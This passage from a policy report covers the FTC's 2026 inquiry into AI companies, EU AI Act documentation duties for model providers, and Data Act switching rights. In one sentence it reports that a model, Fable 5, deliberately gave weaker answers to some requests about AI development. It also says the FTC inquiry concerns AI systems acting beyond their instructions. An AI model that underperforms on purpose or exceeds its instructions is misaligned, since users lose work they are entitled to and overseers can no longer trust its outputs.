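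The FTC's 2026 inquiry has not publicly addressed these questions. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each was more than 50 pages long and sought records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (Asianet Newsable, *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic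 Executives*).

The inquiry is therefore still gathering evidence. Its main subject is AI systems that act beyond their instructions, and none of the reported demands mentions model substitution. But the request for privacy policies and marketing material could matter, because companies make promises about data and model quality in those documents.

States can also act. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws over young people's safety and mental health, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

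### What model providers must tell app vendors

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Act's amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a model's provider to give app vendors up-to-date documentation that helps them understand the model's "capabilities and limitations" and meet their own legal duties.

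The minimum contents stand in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. They include:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policies
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions a vendor needs to build the model into an app
- the type and origin of the training data

The list doesn't include retirement dates, retention periods or changes to safety classifiers. A vendor could argue that the general duty to explain limitations covers more than the list. On that reading, Anthropic would have had to tell vendors that Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to some requests about AI development. The Act also protects trade secrets, which might allow a provider to withhold how such a limit works, but hardly the fact that it exists. This argument rests only on the Act's wording.

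Makers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. Users are entitled to much less information than vendors. They can read a public summary of the training content, and since August 2026 an assistant has had to disclose that it is an AI, unless that is obvious, but it doesn't have to name the model.

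An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed parts of the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the main delay applies only to the chapter on high-risk systems, such as those companies use in recruitment. The amendment left the duties of model providers in place.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties, including documentation for vendors |
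| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine model providers, vendors' right to complain, and most disclosure duties towards users |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are safety components of products |

A vendor that doesn't get the documentation a model provider owes it can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It has to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its complaint. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but a vendor that depends on one provider may still hesitate to accuse that provider. The channel covers only breaches of the Act's rules on models, so Cursor couldn't have used it to stop OpenAI from ending their contract.

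### Switching providers under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since September 2025. A provider may require at most two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) says the move can take up to seven months if the provider proves that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, after which the provider must erase it. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching, but a customer that uses two services side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

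It is debatable whether these rules cover access to a model. The Act applies to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access to shared computing resources that they can quickly scale up or down. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that an API sold to businesses by the token fits this definition because the customer is effectively buying computing power. He considers the case even stronger for models on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, since the Act already covers the underlying cloud service.

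He thinks ordinary consumer chat apps probably fall outside the rules. The Commission's guidance suggests that someone who streams music isn't using a data processing service as such, and a chatbot user similarly pays for answers rather than for data processing. Business versions with administrator controls and custom models come closer to the definition. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice may draw the line elsewhere.

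If Gauci is right, the shop could take its stored prompts, outputs and settings to another provider in a common format. It couldn't take the model's weights, and the old provider wouldn't have to make the payment assistant work elsewhere. The switching rules don't cover test versions offered for a limited time, so they would probably exclude some previews.

The right also helps only customers that want to leave. It doesn't oblige a provider to keep serving a customer or to keep an old model running, so a business that wants either promise needs it in its contract. The Commission has published standard clauses for cloud contracts that cover changes to the terms, termination and continuity of service. They are voluntary, so the shop would have to persuade its provider to accept them.
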